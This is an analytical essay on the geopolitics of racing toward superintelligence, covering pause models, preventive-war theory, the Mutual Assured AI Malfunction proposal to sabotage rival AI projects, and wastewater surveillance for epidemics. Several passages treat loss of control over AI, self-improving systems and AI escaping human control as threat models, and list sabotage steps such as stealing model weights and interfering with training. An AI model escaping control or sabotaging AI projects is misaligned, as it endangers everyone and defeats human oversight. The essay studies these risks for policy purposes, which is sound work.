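A pause has less chance in some other models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A result like this follows whenever a state's own restraint doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, because the state then expects the same loss from catastrophe whether it races or pauses. The case for pausing therefore depends largely on whether it would make the world safer or only hand the dangerous work to someone else.

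### How well the pause holds up

Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications, and the appendix formulas make it possible to test some of them.

Besides racing or pausing fully, states can trim their precautions slightly. Changing the risk in the formula from 15% to 1% raises the first threshold for equal states from 1.59 to 3.76. With a *C* of 2 or 3, then, neither state would start a full race, but each would still be tempted to take a small extra risk for a small gain in speed. If both did so repeatedly, the result would be the gradual slide towards danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Roussel and colleagues expect a middle option to be rational only under very specific circumstances, but judging by their own formula, it could undermine the pause across a wide range of cases.

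More than two players would also make a pause harder. Roussel and colleagues think assuming two is reasonable for now, because so few countries have the computing power and talent. With five equal players in the same kind of contest, a player that broke a general pause would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 53%, and the first threshold would rise from 1.59 to 3.14. A player would need a *C* of about 14.8 to think pausing alone worthwhile. But the first threshold stays below 4.2 however many players join.

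The 15% risk is the least well-supported number in the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. Those forecasts cover advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much of the danger a pause would remove. The 15% figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. Raising it to 30% lowers the first threshold to 0.58, which makes a mutual pause easier to keep, but raises the second to 21.3, which makes a race nearly impossible to leave.

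Two more of the model's assumptions matter for a world with several lasting holders. First, the race in the model ends when one state builds superintelligence, but in reality the loser might continue and build its own. If each state's project carried an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 28%. Second, a "pause" in the model still ends with someone winning safely, so it is closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a ban. A government might value a ban quite differently if it expected the ban to leave it permanently without superintelligence.

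Nobody can confidently place the United States and China on this map, because there is no way to convert a seven-month lag into a lead of 0.1 or 0.2. Roussel and colleagues do offer evidence that governments' estimate of *C* is rising. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Later that year, 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park in England, and several then set up AI safety institutes. In a 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows growing worry, but most of it predates the Trump administration's declaration that it was pursuing "global AI dominance". Setting up an institute to test models is also a much smaller commitment than halting development.

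### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He agreed with the dominance camp that a lead of a few months could be decisive. He also presented the lead as a safety measure, because a country that is well ahead can use some of its lead for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, while one that is level with a rival can't. Under his plan, once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted limits on the technology.

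Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it alone gains a decisive advantage, it matters a great deal who that is, and some other country is already racing or soon will be. Advocates add that researchers need powerful systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, to learn how to control them, so a slower pace would also slow safety work.

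The model of Armstrong and colleagues lends some support to the argument about leads, because a leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. But the leader in their model doesn't have to do anything to get its lead. A real government would have to speed up to extend its lead, which would probably make its rival more hostile and faster too. If the lead doubled and enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the winner would be no safer than before.

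In an essay for RAND's 2025 collection *The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think that AGI might be less prone than people to the errors and emotions that distort decisions, and so might prevent wars that begin in miscalculation. If that is right, the rivals would still have to get through the race first, because the benefit would come only after AGI existed and leaders had learned to rely on it.

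Much of the disagreement over racing follows from the three doctrines Amadori and colleagues describe. Followers of the dominance doctrine would set *W* close to 1 and expect the winner to keep control. They think advanced AI will supply new weapons, crippling cyberattacks and perhaps a defence against nuclear missiles. But they regard China as a serious contender and don't confidently predict an American victory.

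Followers of the extinction doctrine mostly agree with them about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but if nobody can control superintelligence, the race has no winner. The replacement doctrine implies a low *W*, since its followers don't expect AI to let one country prevail over all others. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause between equal states is stable when *W* is below about 0.39, no matter how little harm a catastrophe would do. Distrust could still keep both sides racing, but they would have much less to gain from winning.

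### The case against

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. Earlier arms races posed the first two as well. The danger of war comes partly from a rival's incentive to attack before it falls too far behind. The third danger is new and, in their view, could be the worst, because it might lead to human extinction no matter which country won.

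Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is attractive only to those who believe superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If it could, it could also defeat the armed forces of the country that built it. The first system could bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because rivals would see slower progress in time to keep pace or interfere. Such fast growth would make a loss of control more likely, because methods of control that worked a few months earlier might fail and nobody would have time to develop new ones.

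This argument is specifically against racing for dominance. Much of it does not apply to someone who expects steady progress and a modest advantage for the leader, but that person also has less reason to race.

A country that won the race and kept control of its system would still face a danger at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of a system able to overpower other countries could also use it to overpower their own, for example in a coup. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. A race makes such a takeover more likely because it rewards secrecy and leaves little time for public oversight.

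Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the claim that faster progress helps safety research. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable system a developer could handle safely with the most capable one it has built. The developer has to stop when its systems are about to become more capable than it can safely handle. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a developer that can't stop when the results are bad. Racing also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models. If it doubles the pace, they have half as long before a more capable generation replaces the current one.

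They accept that AI can do some of the safety work. But alignment removes only one of the five catastrophic risks they list, leaving deliberate misuse, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to obedient machines. Reducing those risks takes laws, institutions and agreements between governments, which faster models can speed up only to a limited extent.

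They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country with today's AI might be helpless against a rival with much more advanced systems but able to resist one only one step ahead. To get much further ahead, the leader would have to prevent theft, and developers have reached only about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means a company could withstand the best-resourced state spies. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race.

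Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, partly because they see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of them sincerely believe it, while others may have a commercial interest in spreading it. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

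There is some evidence on the other side. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses the plan to argue against an American pause. A company's plan is weak evidence of a government's intentions, but a secret state programme would be hard to see from outside. Still, the absence of an obvious race suggests that the two countries aren't yet locked into one.

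Whether or not they agree to stop, the two countries could share ways of keeping AI under control, since neither gains if the other's system escapes. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Better safety methods would let a developer be more careful without slowing down, so sharing them could reduce the danger even between rivals. A country would find it much harder to share methods that also made models more capable or more useful to an army.

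## Sudden shifts of power, preventive attack and sabotage

A state that is losing a race can speed up, give up, or attack the leader while it is still strong enough to succeed. Political scientists call the last option a preventive attack: the state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Their theories of when states do this are older than the rivalry over AI.

### Why a deal normally beats a war

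In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen, since war is destructive and both sides would have been better off agreeing to the final settlement without fighting.

In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the first state would win with probability *p*, and war costs it *a* and the second state *b* (as shares of the stakes), both prefer peace when the first state's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This interval is called the bargaining range. It exists whenever war is costly, the states can divide what they are arguing over, and their leaders don't enjoy gambling.

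Private information can hide the range of deals that both states would prefer to war. If both feel certain of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, so no split of $100 satisfies both. In this example, no deal is possible once both put their chances of winning above 70%. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same facts would reach the same estimate, so they disagree only when each knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength or concealing its plans.

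AI could reduce such misjudgments by giving both governments a fuller and more similar picture of how a war would go. It could also increase them, because a state can parade its missiles but can't reveal a way into a rival's network without prompting the rival to close it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Fearon is more hopeful on this point. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with RAND, he suggests that if neither side can be sure its own systems will work, both may hesitate to start anything complicated.

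### When no concession is enough

The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which two sides would both gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it later. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of two years. The declining state would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance next year, when its rival will have far better AI. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

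- Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining state.
- Fighting next year would be worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rival could then take everything without a war.
- The most the rival can give up this year is the whole of this year's share, which is worth 1.

The declining state therefore attacks, even though its rival has offered it everything it can today. Both states would do better if they split the total 60 to 40 in both years. The declining state would receive 1.2 instead of the 1.1 it gets from war, and the rising state 0.8 instead of 0.7. But next year the rising state could take the whole total, and nobody could make it keep its promise to share.

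Both states in this example know each other's strength and want to avoid the losses of war. As Fearon points out, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Better intelligence gathering doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because a state that knows its position is about to collapse has a clearer reason to strike than one that is unsure.

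The result depends on the numbers. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 30%, its threat to fight next year would still be worth 0.2, and its rival could concede enough to avoid war. If war did more than 0.2 of damage to each side, fighting now would be worth less than a full concession. A longer rivalry makes war more attractive. If the rivalry has no end date and each year counts for 90% of the one before, all the years together are worth 10. Fighting now is then worth 6 minus the damage from war, but the rival can still concede only one year's share before it becomes stronger, so the declining state gains from war unless the damage exceeds 5, half of everything at stake. Believing that an AI advantage will be permanent is therefore especially dangerous.

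Fearon suggests that a rising state might benefit from giving away some of the sources of its strength, as European powers once let each other make compensating territorial gains. The equivalent in AI would be sharing chips or models with a rival. American limits on chip sales do the opposite, although they also slow China's development of AI systems that Washington fears.

Fearon uses the First World War to illustrate the problem. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared that Russia's army would keep growing. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but Austria and Germany could not have enforced the promise later. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

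Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that cannot be divided are really commitment problems. This would apply to a war over AI dominance, which only one state can have. Two governments could agree that one would build superintelligence and share the proceeds, but the other would have no way to enforce that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state has built it. The size of the risk depends on how far AI could shift the balance of power between states with nuclear weapons.

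### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military advantage. New drones, or a cyberattack that could wreck a country's infrastructure, might give a state great power over its rivals but leave their nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that deterrent too. AI might make the oceans "transparent", exposing submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and locate mobile launchers on land. It might also help build a defence against any missiles that survived a first strike.

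Fearon explains why this would be so hard in his chapter for Perry World House. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can still win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

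A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the chance of success, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. A plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time if every step had to work. The defender can also add decoys and move its weapons at random. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, they could operate in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of the ships that hunt them.

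Missile defence faces similar difficulties. An attacker can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs without missiles. Fearon thinks Russia worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly in response to American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited them.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI could permanently remove a nuclear deterrent, but they are less reassuring about the first months of a sudden lead. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the target's forces stayed as they are now, and that the arms race to restore deterrence could be dangerous. But the leader would also need time to manufacture new sensors and weapons and train people to use them. To gain a monopoly, it would have to do this faster than its rival could move and disguise its existing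 weapons.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can set limits to superintelligence. They argue that a danger that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. They also point out that unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to act in a crisis. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, attacking is worth $55 to each side, and no split of $100 can give both that much. If the first attacker wins only 60% of the time, attacking is worth $40 and a deal is still possible. Fearon thinks the advantage of attacking first is rarely large enough to rule out a deal, but even a smaller advantage leaves less room for diplomacy.

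### Would a government attack?

If a nuclear deterrent survives, a preventive war is very unlikely to be worth fighting. In the two-year example, war stops being worthwhile once its losses reach a fifth of one year's stakes, and a nuclear war would cause far greater losses than that. Even in the version with no end date, the threshold is half of everything at stake.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both ideas came after everyone had seen the power of nuclear weapons, and the United States acted on neither.

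In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make preventive attacks more or less likely and apply them to AGI. They consider an attack improbable, while Hendrycks and colleagues are among those most worried about one. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to increase the danger of war between great powers.

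Leaders' beliefs may matter more than AI's actual capabilities. In a chapter for Perry World House, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that a preventive attack requires both a motive and a leader who decides that force will work. Chinese leaders might have no motive to attack if they were content to copy American advances soon afterwards. But a state that already had AGI might attack to keep its rivals from catching up.

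Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also leave them unprepared for a system that escaped control. Effective warnings about superintelligence could therefore also give governments a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to risk war if it became clear that a rival's leading systems were improving themselves very quickly. They also think existing tensions over Taiwan could grow into war, since it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

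Leaders who would never order a missile strike might still approve a secret cyberattack on a rival's data centre if it would delay the rival's project at little cost and with little risk of retaliation.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this temptation into a system of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

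The argument is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of it and uses it to dominate others or loses control and endangers everyone. States will therefore watch each other's projects and interfere when they become alarmed.

Interference is also relatively easy, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Large data centres stand above ground, where hypersonic missiles can reach them. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. An underground data centre would still depend on employees whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit and on software that hackers could attack. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, whether or not they have recognised it.

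They arrange the possible actions in order of severity:

1. Espionage against developers' offices, devices and communications.
2. Covert sabotage, including the theft of model weights and hidden interference with training.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

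The two sides are supposed to make this ladder clear in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities, preparing more cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles, and keeping advanced chips away from extremists. States would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and inspections, perhaps by AI, could help. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

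A state practising MAIM disables a rival's AI project before it has done any harm, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM as a temporary arrangement that gives states time to develop ways of checking on each other.

### Can rivals see the danger in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can't see each other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less equipment than they expected. A breakthrough might also come faster than analysts could interpret it, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories.

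A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example of the second mistake, China buys chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the US government mistakes the purchase for a rush to build superintelligence.

Such mistakes could be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is making a real bid, and that intelligence agencies detect nine out of ten real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. Only 16% of their alarms would be correct. Additional holders increase the danger, because under MAIM any one alarmed rival may attack. If four rivals watched one project, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, at least one would raise a false alarm in 34% of years without a real bid.

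*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. It argues that governments would be just as frightened and badly informed without MAIM, and less able to explain themselves. It also argues that inspections and regular talks would make mistakes rarer. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* partly supports this view. It predicts that China will track American projects closely and that American security probably could not prevent this. It adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's type of model can lead to superintelligence, so they might not be alarmed by what they saw.

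Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty. But under MAIM, governments would prepare attacks and announce when they would use them, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. Arnold adds that each side could speed up its own project through the spying that MAIM requires, and would have reason to deceive the other about its progress.

### Is there a clear line, and is the threat credible?

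Deterrence also requires a state to know roughly what will provoke an attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, the point at which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that such systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier limits.

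They also argue that a vague red line can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is weak in one respect, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company can automate its research gradually and in private. In another chapter for Perry World House, Miles Brundage prefers to link threats to violations of agreed safety standards, which would give both sides the same definition of the offence.

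Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues examine the proposal in more detail in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Their main objection to the proposal's logic, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

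A simple calculation supports the objection. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, a state that races wins the prize with probability 1 − *s*. If failing leaves it no worse off than stopping, racing is the better choice for any *s* below 1. But if stopping brought benefits worth 30% of the prize, racing would be the better choice only when *s* was below 0.7. The threat of sabotage therefore works much better when combined with a good offer, such as a share in the technology or a believable promise that the rival will stop too.

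Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Sabotage slows the project, and protecting against it takes money and engineers away from research. A state that continued despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. They expect most states to prefer inspections to constant sabotage, so deterrence could gradually lead to agreements.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence and that a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker, because an attack is meant to disable the project. That makes the threat easier to carry out, but a victim that couldn't identify the attacker might retaliate against the wrong country.

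The dispute is partly about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. In a real crisis, each side could sincerely hold one of these views.

### Is sabotage becoming easier?

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured advances in AI models' hacking skill that suggest breaking into computer networks is becoming easier. Open-weight models follow the leading models within months, so states without a leading AI company, and eventually criminals, may gain some of the same ability.

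But the company network that the institute simulated had no defenders. An AI company would have people and software looking for intruders, and it could use its own best models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploited them. After breaking in, a saboteur carrying out MAIM would also have to delay the project for long enough to matter. The published results don't show that AI can do this against a well-defended developer.

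The state that has fallen behind has the most reason to sabotage the leader, but its models are probably worse at hacking, as Kimi K3 was in the institute's tests. China's human hackers may make up for some of this, and American laboratories' security is still too weak to keep out the best-resourced state spies. If the laboratories improved their security, MAIM would be a much weaker deterrent. A rival that had counted on cyberattacks might then have to choose between using missiles and accepting defeat.

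States could also reduce the motive for sabotage by making it less damaging to fall behind. Mazarr proposes restraint, reassurance and greater resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy would prepare the United States to withstand and counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever reached AGI first. In the two-year example, such preparations would help if they kept the declining state's chance of winning next year above 20%, because its rival could then offer it enough to keep the peace.

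## How AI could help detect and stop epidemics

A new virus threatens every holder of advanced AI, so disease control is one area where better AI could make all of them safer. How much AI could help depends on where time is lost between the first infection and an effective response.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has concluded that an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began in February 2026, months before it was declared, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Bos (2026) reports in *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* that a series of deaths had frightened people around the mining town of Mongbwalu by 30 March, a health worker there fell ill in late April, WHO heard of an unknown and deadly illness on 5 May, and the government declared an outbreak on 15 May. Doctors had mistaken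 some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Nibramich (2026) explains in *WHO says Ebola outbreak began months before declaration* that laboratories had also tested for the more common Ebola virus, but the cause was the rare Bundibugyo virus. By 7 September WHO had recorded more than 6,700 confirmed cases and 3,200 deaths in the country, according to Axadle's *Ebola Outbreak in DR Congo May Have Gone Undetected for Months*.

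*Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali et al., 2026) estimates that cases doubled about every 10 days early in the outbreak. If cases doubled at that rate from 30 March, they grew about 24-fold in the 46 days before the declaration.

### Scanning reports of illness

WHO's main tool for spotting outbreaks in public information is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which searches large volumes of news and other published material in near real time. More than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO launched version 2.0 in October 2025. The EIOS team says this version adds AI, new data sources and a multilingual interface.

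In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office says that epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. His figure covers the whole effort, not just AI's contribution. When cases double every 10 days, a response that starts five days sooner faces about 30% fewer cases. That reduction is useful but small compared with what the Congo lost.

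EIOS can't find an outbreak that nobody has written about. The Red Cross report that described the fear around Mongbwalu is dated 16 May, the day after the declaration. AI might have helped more inside the clinics. If nurses had entered symptoms on a phone, a program could have flagged that several supposed malaria patients were bleeding and suggested a wider set of tests, though somebody would still have needed to stock them.

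### Looking for viruses in sewage

People shed many viruses into sewage whether or not they see a doctor. Most sewage monitoring uses PCR, which copies and detects a chosen stretch of genetic code, so it finds only what the laboratory is looking for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus nobody expected. But human viruses make up only about one in 10,000 of the sequences from American city sewage, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026). Most of the rest comes from bacteria.

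A sequencing machine produces millions or billions of short stretches of code, known as reads. The number that will come from a given virus is

expected pathogen reads = total reads × the pathogen's share of reads.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the share of sequencing reads from sewage that come from a given virus in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by combining 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies with local infection figures. When 1% of people catch the COVID-19 virus in a week, a billion reads would contain on average about 0.4 to 240 reads of the virus, depending on the study. If only 0.01% of people caught it that week, they would contain about 0.004 to 2.4.

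One stray read proves little, so Grimm and colleagues mostly require 100 reads, added up over the weeks, before they count a virus as detected. The share rises in step with new infections, which gives a simple rule:

reads so far = weekly reads × share at 1% × percentage of people infected so far.

With a billion reads a week and the highest share, the total reaches 100 when about 0.4% of people have caught the virus, which is about 4,000 people in a city of a million. The table applies the rule to all three data sets that included the COVID-19 virus and adds the study's cost estimates for one site.

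| Origin of the sewage | Share at 1% weekly infections | Infected before detection, at a billion reads a week | Yearly cost to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost to detect at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco area | 2.4 in ten million | 0.4% | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | about 0.6 in ten million | 1.7% | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 3.8 in ten billion | never detected | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

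The best and worst shares differ by a factor of about 600, even after adjusting for how many people were ill. Rainwater, the temperature and length of the sewers, and laboratory methods probably all contribute to the difference. A city couldn't tell from these figures alone whether such a system would work there. Norovirus, which spreads through faeces, is much easier to find and would cost at most $141,000 a year to detect at 1%.

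The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater sequencing data comes from CASPER, an American network of laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people, with about a billion pairs of reads per sample. The data follow the same trends as PCR and clinical tests for COVID-19, influenza A and another common respiratory virus. In a separate set of 78 weekly samples, sequencing matched PCR only moderately for COVID-19 but also detected H5N1 bird flu, according to a review on PREreview.

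CASPER's most impressive result so far is detecting a single case of measles in sewage from over a million people. Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*, found 43 measles reads among more than 900 million from a treatment plant near Chicago. The reads matched a virus sample from a child who had caught measles abroad. PCR confirmed the virus in that day's sewage but found none in samples from a week before, four days before or a week after, so sampling on a different day might have missed the case.

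The finding did not change the response, because local health departments already knew about the case. The network has since detected measles 21 times. But SecureBio Detection, a non-profit that helps run it, points out that nobody has counted how many cases it missed in the same areas.

### What earlier detection buys

If infections double every five days, lowering the detection threshold tenfold means detecting an outbreak log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings earlier, or about 17 days. In the example above, the alarm would come after about 400 infections instead of 4,000. Contact tracers might find and isolate most of 400 people and their contacts, but they would probably fail with 4,000. With the Congolese outbreak's doubling time of 10 days, the same improvement would bring detection forward by 33 days.

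Laboratory delays can cancel the whole gain. Poretsky and colleagues received the sequencing data 19 days after they collected the sample. If infections double every five days, they grow 14-fold in that time, so a virus that had reached 0.4% of a city would have reached almost 6% before anyone saw the result. CASPER's fastest turnaround so far is seven days, for a measles sample from March 2026. At the same doubling rate, infections would grow only 2.6-fold in seven days. Cutting the delay from 19 days to seven helps about as much as sequencing five times as many reads. SecureBio Detection thinks three days is eventually possible with enough investment.

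Sampling travellers can also improve the odds. Long-distance passengers can carry a virus around the world within days, and aircraft waste hasn't passed through miles of sewer full of bacteria. McLaren and his collaborators compared pooled aircraft waste from Boston's airport with sewage from the city's treatment plant. The share of human viruses was typically 13 times higher in the aircraft waste. When one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, that would cut the sequencing cost of finding the virus from about $1,000 per sample to $75. However, the comparison covered only four days at one airport. Aircraft samples also contain waste from far fewer people, so they may miss a rare infection.

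### Unknown and engineered viruses

Finding 43 measles reads is relatively easy for software that has the measles genome to compare them with. For a virus nobody has seen before, one approach is to look for any sequence whose abundance grows exponentially from week to week. SecureBio Detection, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, tried this on 84 billion pairs of reads from one city. Its *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that the method found growing organisms, but so many short sequences were growing that the software couldn't assemble them all. The group turned to other methods that it expected to have ready sooner. Detecting completely new viruses is the main attraction of metagenomic sequencing, but it is also the part furthest from working as an alarm.

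Engineered viruses leave a more specific clue. If somebody has inserted new genetic code into a known virus, some sequencing reads will cross the join, so that one end matches the virus and the other doesn't. Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* describes software that looks for such joins. In 35 billion pairs of reads it raised 14 alerts. Thirteen were false, and one was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. By July 2025 the software had processed 892 billion pairs and raised 413 alerts, a similar rate. It would be worse at detecting a virus designed from scratch, because there might be no recognisable original on either side of a join.

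At that rate, 30 sites each producing a billion pairs a week would raise about 14 alerts a week. A network covering the whole American population at the same density would raise about 360. Experts can dismiss most false alarms quickly, but some harmless detections look alarming at first. In November 2025, CASPER detected mumps downstream of an international airport, with a genome unlike the strains then circulating. The virus was a vaccine strain used outside the United States, presumably from a recently vaccinated traveller.

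### How much of this is AI?

SecureBio Detection now gives flagged reads to leading AI models, along with a search tool and written criteria. The models settle the clear cases, which has reduced the work for human reviewers by about 80%. If the same reduction applied to alerts about engineered viruses, experts would have about 70 alerts a week to check from the national network above, instead of 360. AI would then make a much larger network practical, though it wouldn't increase the amount of virus in the sample.

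Most of the measured gains in sensitivity and speed come from other sources. The table converts several improvements into days of warning, again assuming that infections double every five days.

| Improvement | Gain | Extra warning | What produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many reads | 10-fold | 17 days | money or cheaper sequencing |
| Aircraft waste instead of city sewage | 13-fold | 19 days | choice of sample |
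| Probes that pick out known respiratory viruses | 65-fold in Southern California | 30 days | laboratory chemistry |
| Results in 7 days instead of 19 | 12 days saved | 12 days | faster laboratory work, partly automated |
| Recognising a virus from 10 reads instead of 100 | 10-fold | 17 days | better software, possibly AI |

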